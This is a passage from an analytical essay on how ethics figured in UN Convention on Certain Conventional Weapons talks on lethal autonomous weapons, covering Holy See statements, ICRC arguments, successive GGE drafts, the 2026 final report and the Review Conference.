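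By 2021 the Holy See was trying to turn the principle into rules. It submitted a working paper, *Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3), to that December's review conference. Its delegate, John Putzer, told the conference that human supervision of weapons must be "adequate, meaningful, and consistent" (Zengarini, 2021, *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*). Adequate supervision preserves ethical principles and ensures compliance with IHL. Meaningful supervision keeps the human person as the reference point for research, development and use, even where no specific law applies. Consistent supervision means that a weapon can never contradict the main purpose a human authority has set for it. Putzer also asked for treaty negotiations, a moratorium on developing and using the weapons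 in the meantime, and an international organisation to share AI for peaceful purposes.

The demand for supervision is weaker than the principle Tomasi stated. Suppose a drone searches an area for enemy soldiers while an operator watches a screen and can call it back. If it kills a man who fits its target profile, it has done what its commander wanted, so the supervision was consistent and may have been adequate. But the drone selected the man and the operator only failed to stop it, so this kind of supervision is not enough if a human must make each decision over life and death.

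### Choices and decisions

In March 2024, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, a later Holy See representative in Geneva, told the GGE that machines are "objects and not subjects" and cannot truly think, feel, decide or answer for their actions (Merlo, 2024, *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons*). On 26 August, he cited the 2021 working paper for the claim that no set of algorithms, however complex, can replicate the human capacity for moral judgement (Balestrero, 2024, *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*).

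He then borrowed the distinction between choices and decisions that Pope Francis had drawn for G7 leaders that June. A machine makes a choice when its algorithm picks one option from several. A human being can also make a decision, which requires a practical evaluation. An ethical decision takes account of the values at stake and the duties that follow from them, as well as the outcome.

A weapon might, for instance, detect two men carrying rifles and attack the one who better fits its profile. The Pope would call this a choice. Engineers could improve such choices by adding rules about surrender, wounds and nearby civilians, perhaps until they matched those of a conscientious soldier. Better performance would not answer the Holy See's objection, because it would still deny that the machine had decided anything when the machine does not recognise a duty towards either man.

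Balestrero asked for an immediate moratorium and a legally binding treaty. He welcomed the references to control and human judgement in the Chair's rolling text, but wanted a clearer shared understanding of those terms. He said that growing awareness of the ethical problems had produced a *conscience publique* (public conscience) that states could not ignore.

The Holy See has kept to this position since. The Holy See (2025) told a UN meeting in New York that it strongly supported a binding instrument prohibiting the weapons by 2026. It called human control over life-and-death decisions a matter of both moral responsibility and legal accountability. In February 2026 its representative Daniel Pacho addressed the Conference on Disarmament, a separate UN-linked negotiating body in Geneva. He said that when autonomous weapons become the combatants, human moral judgement "disappears, as does the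 burden of responsibility". Crux (2026) reported that he again called for an immediate moratorium.

Pope Leo XIV addressed the subject in *Magnifica humanitas*, the encyclical he released on 25 May 2026. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter and carries more authority within the Church than a diplomat's speech. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes his view that nobody may delegate the decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes". He wrote that the decision must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". Engineers may learn to explain what their systems do, which would resolve the problem of opacity, but Leo's objection to automated processes would remain.

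### What a secular state could accept

Part of this case depends on Christian belief. In 2025 the Holy See described human dignity as "God-given", and Catholic teaching bases this dignity on the belief that God created people in his own image. That belief also supports the Church's confidence that a machine can never be a moral subject.

A secular state can reach some of the same conclusions without relying on religion. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights declares everyone equal in dignity without mentioning God. Most governments would probably also agree that today's machines have no conscience, and that a decision to kill should be made by someone who can feel compassion and answer for the result.

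The word "never" is much harder to defend on secular grounds. Someone who thinks moral judgement depends on how a mind works, whatever it is made of, has no reason to rule out that a machine could one day have it. A treaty doesn't need to settle this question, because for anyone who accepts the rest of the argument, it is enough that present and foreseeable weapons lack moral judgement.

The ICRC avoids the question almost entirely. In 2018 it argued that an attack must be connected to a human intention, and a machine with a conscience of its own would not provide that connection. The ICRC and the Holy See also ask for different things. The ICRC would permit autonomous attacks on military objects within limits, and it works to regulate war without taking a position on whether states should fight. The Holy See wants to halt the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons while states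 negotiate, and it calls for the abolition of war.

### Are people still responsible?

Critics can argue that people remain responsible for what autonomous weapons do, because engineers program the weapons and commanders launch them. An army can name the officer who authorises each launch and hold that officer accountable for the results. The ICRC accepts that this deals with legal responsibility "to some extent", and presumes that armed forces already do this with their existing autonomous weapons.

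The Holy See's premise that machines are objects helps its critics. If it is true, only people can be responsible for what machines do, as with any other tool. An officer who launches a weapon without being able to foresee what it will hit is reckless and deserves blame. Tomasi's claim in 2014 that the weapons make it "impossible to hold anyone sufficiently accountable" is therefore too strong as a moral claim, even if prosecutors would struggle to prove a crime. Pacho's remark that the burden of responsibility disappears is too strong for the same reason. In his encyclical, Leo takes a more defensible position by asking for clearly defined responsibility at every stage, from design to use, which assumes that people can assign it.

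The ICRC's reply to the critics is better. The ICRC says it is "not enough" for humans to have developed, deployed and activated the weapon, because accepting blame for a death is different from having had a reason to cause it. A commander might accept responsibility for everything a drone does and still be unable to say why it was right to kill a particular man at a particular moment. The ICRC also describes a "moral buffer", in which operators come to see the computer as a legitimate authority and shift responsibility onto it. If that happens, naming a responsible officer may not make anyone think much harder before a launch. Training might reduce that problem, but it would not give the commander a reason for a killing she did not foresee.

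The strength of this reply, like that of the dignity objection, depends on how long and how widely the weapon searches. The ICRC's 2018 report left open how close the connection between intention and attack has to be.

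## What did states write about ethics, and what did they leave out?

In 2019 the CCW's parties agreed that ethics should help to guide their work on autonomous weapons. Over the next seven years, delegations got references to ethics added to the drafts and later removed. In 2026 the parties' expert group cut a reference to "ethical considerations" before adopting its final report. Much of the dispute over the drafts was about other terms, such as "human control" and "international law".

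### Ethics as a guide to the talks

In 2019, the parties adopted eleven guiding principles that the GGE on LAWS had recommended earlier that year. In the opening sentence, quoted in Article 36's *A critical commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), states affirmed that international law "as well as relevant ethical perspectives" should guide the group's continued work. Article 36 notes that the 2019 version added only one paragraph to the list as it stood at the end of 2018.

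This commitment covered only what diplomats should bear in mind at their meetings and put no limit on what an army could do. It also did not specify whose ethics was relevant. Russia and the United States, which argued that year that autonomy could make attacks more precise, could have called sparing civilians an ethical perspective too.

Some delegations wanted more attention to ethics. The draft report of August 2019 called for further legal, technological and military work, and a late version added the words "ethical acceptability". Human Rights Watch (2019) told the meeting that this was too little, since the Holy See and a dozen states had raised ethical and moral considerations that day.

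In December 2021 the parties renewed the group's mandate and kept the sentence about ethical perspectives. They also asked for "expertise on legal, military, and technological aspects", but not on ethics. The GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) contains both passages. In its conclusions that year, the group repeated that ethical perspectives should continue to guide its work, but the new mandate it recommended a few lines later kept the list of expertise and left out the sentence on ethics. The report gives no reason. The new mandate also left out international law and the UN Charter, so the drafters may have just wanted a shorter text.

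The parties used the same list in the mandate for the 2023 sessions, which UNODA quotes, and again that November in the three-year mandate reproduced in the CCW's *Final report* (2025). Neither mandate mentions ethics, but the first did not rule it out, because it required the group to build on its earlier conclusions, which included the sentence about ethical perspectives.

The group's report of May 2023 set a purely legal test. Its main conclusion was that states must not use these weapons if they are "incapable of being used in compliance with international humanitarian law". Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023) called this circular, since it forbids only what the law already forbids. A machine that obeyed the law perfectly would pass the test. The ICRC's *Statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2023) said that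 the report's structure could form the basis for new rules, but that more specific rules were needed to address ethical and other concerns.

### The objections of August 2024

Under the new mandate, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group and drafted the rolling text. In August 2024 the text mentioned neither ethics nor human rights law, according to *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* (Varella, 2024). Laura Varella follows the talks for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that campaigns for a treaty. She reports that Austria, Brazil, the Holy See, Sri Lanka, Switzerland and a group of 16 mostly Latin American states objected to the omission. The 16 repeated the ICRC's point that existing IHL does not answer all the humanitarian, legal and ethical questions, and wanted the text to draw on ethics, human rights law, international criminal law, environmental rules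 and several other sources.

No delegation in Varella's account argued that ethics was irrelevant. The states that wanted a narrower text objected to other wording, though some of their reasons could also apply to ethics. Israel wanted to keep the word "lethal" because discussing non-lethal force might lead the group into policing, which Israel considered outside the CCW's mandate and expertise. China and India made similar remarks. The United States opposed a requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It said these concepts lacked consensus, were not required by existing IHL and did not belong in a legal instrument. Russia reported the view that they were not legal categories and proposed deleting the paragraph.

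These objections are serious. Commanders and courts already have to apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, but an army could not easily know what it must do to satisfy an "ethical consideration". A government that expects autonomous weapons to reduce civilian deaths also has a humanitarian reason to resist vague conditions that might delay them.

Russia and the United States also wanted to stay close to language the group had already agreed, as did India and Israel. This was a poor reason for leaving out ethics, because the agreed language included "relevant ethical perspectives", which all four had accepted more than once. Pakistan replied that the group would not have needed a three-year mandate just to readopt its old conclusions. Austria answered the argument about scope by predicting that these systems would be used in all kinds of contexts, so it wanted the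 group to consider human rights law.

### A session on ethics in New York

In May 2025 the UN General Assembly held informal consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, including a session on ethics. Peter Asaro, whose argument about arbitrary killing Heyns had reported, spoke for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics that supports a ban. In ICRAC's *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025), he said that ethics had not been the main subject of substantive discussion at the GGE for many years.

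The General Assembly can discuss any aspect of the weapons, including their use by police, so a delegation there could not dismiss ethics as outside the mandate. It can adopt resolutions by vote, so no single government could block one. But the consultations were for discussion, and states went on drafting the rolling text in Geneva.

Asaro questioned the line between law and ethics at the session. IHL requires a commander to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack. Asaro called this judgement "fundamentally moral", because it compares things that have no natural common measure, such as a bridge's value to an army and the lives of the people on it. A programmer who assigned numbers to them would be choosing arbitrarily. If he is right, even a text confined to IHL relies on moral judgement. However, military planners already use rough numerical estimates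 of civilian deaths, so the objection must be that a machine would act on the numbers without a person judging the result.

Asaro also distinguished between attacking a tank, while accepting that its crew may die, and programming a weapon to attack people. In the second case, he argued, killing a human being becomes the machine's goal. This distinction is not enough by itself, since a sniper also aims at a person. Asaro's stronger point was that using a human target profile amounts to "pre-authorizing" deaths, which resembled Heyns's objection to deciding them in advance.

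By May 2025, the rolling text mentioned ethics. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists new versions from November 2024, March 2025 and 12 May 2025. On 13 May, Asaro welcomed a passage in the latest draft under which states should ensure "assessment of legal obligations and ethical considerations by a human", particularly regarding the effects of selecting and engaging targets. This passage went much further than the 2019 principles because it gave a task to a person in the chain of command.

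### From a human assessment to "due regard"

In the draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS weakened the passage. It still wanted a human to assess legal obligations, but asked states only to ensure "due regard for ethical considerations", without specifying who should have this regard or when. A defence ministry might satisfy this wording by holding an ethics review before buying the weapon, and no commander would then have to consider ethics before an attack. Both versions used "should", so neither would have created a firm duty even in a treaty.

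Other parts of the December draft met some ethical concerns without mentioning ethics. The draft stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and asked states to restrict the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon could make on its own. These limits bring the commander's decision closer to each killing, which is what the ICRC's ethical argument requires. But the draft justified them as ways to anticipate and control the weapon's effects. A state with a very predictable weapon could therefore argue for looser limits, even if the weapon spent days searching for people to attack.

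States still disagreed over the term "human control" in March 2026. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that some delegations opposed it because it did not appear in existing IHL. The United States proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. An officer could meet that standard by thinking carefully before launch, even if he had little influence over what the weapon did afterwards. Many delegations rejected the phrase as too weak to protect civilians or uphold international law. Pakistan argued that a safeguard should be judged by whether it meets present challenges, regardless of whether its wording is already in IHL.

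### A definition with an ethical problem inside it

The group's last session began on 31 August 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-generated transcript, records that the Chair had turned his June rolling text into a draft final report in July, then circulated further suggestions in August. He asked delegations to avoid "lengthy and conceptual discussions" because only about 30 hours of meeting time remained.

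The draft definition of LAWS still raised one conceptual problem, which was what counts as a specific group of targets. The draft excluded a weapon from the category if the people carrying out the attack had determined the specific target or group of targets. In the United Nations transcript of 1 September, Norway's delegate gave the example of a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road. Soldiers scattered across a battlefield would not be a specific group merely because they were enemy combatants. According to the 4 September transcript, the Chair put on record a similar understanding that a particular formation identified by the personnel would qualify, but a class of targets from which the weapon made its own selection would not.

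This is close to the difference between the officer's barrage on the wood and the searching drone. The delegates also argued about timing. The Chair had suggested that a weapon should fall outside the definition only if people had also determined the "moment of engagement". Israel objected that the critical judgement is complete once a human has determined the target. China said that passively activated weapons had existed since the First World War and that their operators could not know the moment in advance, so the wording would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the definition. Norway and several others preferred to refer to the circumstances of the engagement. Singapore replied that an operator can anticipate those circumstances but cannot determine them.

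Someone who objects to machine killing in principle has reason to side with Norway, because the situation can change after a commander has chosen the target. But the delegates who spoke on this point treated it as a question of feasibility and scope, not ethics. The definition only determines which weapons the rules cover and would not itself ban any.

### The final report

On 3 September the Chair presented a revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript, he deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL because some delegations refused "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. In their first reactions neither they nor Switzerland mentioned ethics, although all three had objected to its absence in 2024. They may still have held that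 objection, since the Chair had asked for only a few points and had moved the paragraphs on the human role to an informal session that evening. Portugal said that the ethical and legal framework for military AI was lacking or unclear, but it supported the text as a good compromise.

The next day, the Chair proposed that the parties "stop the clock" and reconvene in another room at 7.30 pm. This probably explains why he later dated the adoption to 4 September, while Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement that Saturday, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

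According to Human Rights Watch, the group removed all the draft's references to ethical considerations, to the design and development of the weapons, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The final report also refers only to IHL, where the draft had referred to international law more broadly. It does affirm that compliance with the law requires human judgement and control.

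Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text, but it does not say which government wanted the ethical phrase removed, or why. Türkiye's statement on 4 September comes closest to a public explanation. Its delegate accepted the report on the understanding that references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control. A state with this view might see "ethical considerations" as an additional standard and refuse it. But the delegate did not mention ethics, so attributing the deletion to Türkiye or to this reasoning would be a guess.

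### Why "only IHL" matters

The December draft called for human judgement and control to ensure compliance with "international law, in particular IHL". This wording left room for Heyns's argument, which relies on the rights to life and dignity in human rights law. A government could have said that control must be close enough to respect those rights as well as the laws of war. If IHL is the only standard, control only has to be close enough to make an attack lawful under IHL.

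The change does not release any state from its human rights treaties. The broader wording would not have settled the matter in Heyns's favour either. The International Court of Justice said in a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the right to life continues to apply in war, but that IHL determines which killings are arbitrary. On that view, Heyns and Asaro would still have to show that IHL requires a human decision. The narrower wording matters more for policing and border control, where IHL usually does not apply and the law allows officers to kill in far fewer circumstances. Amnesty International had warned the group in 2024 that weapons often move from the battlefield to police and border forces.

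The Martens Clause offers another way to bring ethics into IHL, and the December draft repeated it. Human Rights Watch does not mention the clause among the deletions, and the Chair did not mention it when he went through his main changes on 3 September, so it may still be in the report. This is weak evidence, because negotiations continued after he spoke. Whether the report includes the clause makes little legal difference, since the CCW's preamble has contained nearly the same sentence since 1980.

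The same two lists also omit a more important point, the December draft's request that states restrict LAWS to "military objects". If "objects" excludes people, this restriction comes close to the ban on targeting humans that the ICRC wanted, though only as something states "should" do. The ICRC (2026) evidently did not think such wording was enough, since it proposed its explicit ban after reviewing the July draft. Asaro had also warned that a lawyer might classify foot soldiers as military objects. The restriction's stated purpose was to reduce harm to civilians, which gives no reason to protect enemy soldiers from LAWS.

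### The Review Conference

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held their Review Conference from 16 to 21 November 2026. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the call for a binding protocol, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia maintained that existing international humanitarian law governs the technology, and cited an earlier paper in which it had argued for balancing humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.

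The conference told the GGE to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028, using the September elements, but put off deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, defended the decision as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots complained that the decision would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

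The choice of starting text puts supporters of ethical wording at a disadvantage. They could refuse to remove the phrase while it was in the draft, but now they have to persuade every party to restore it.
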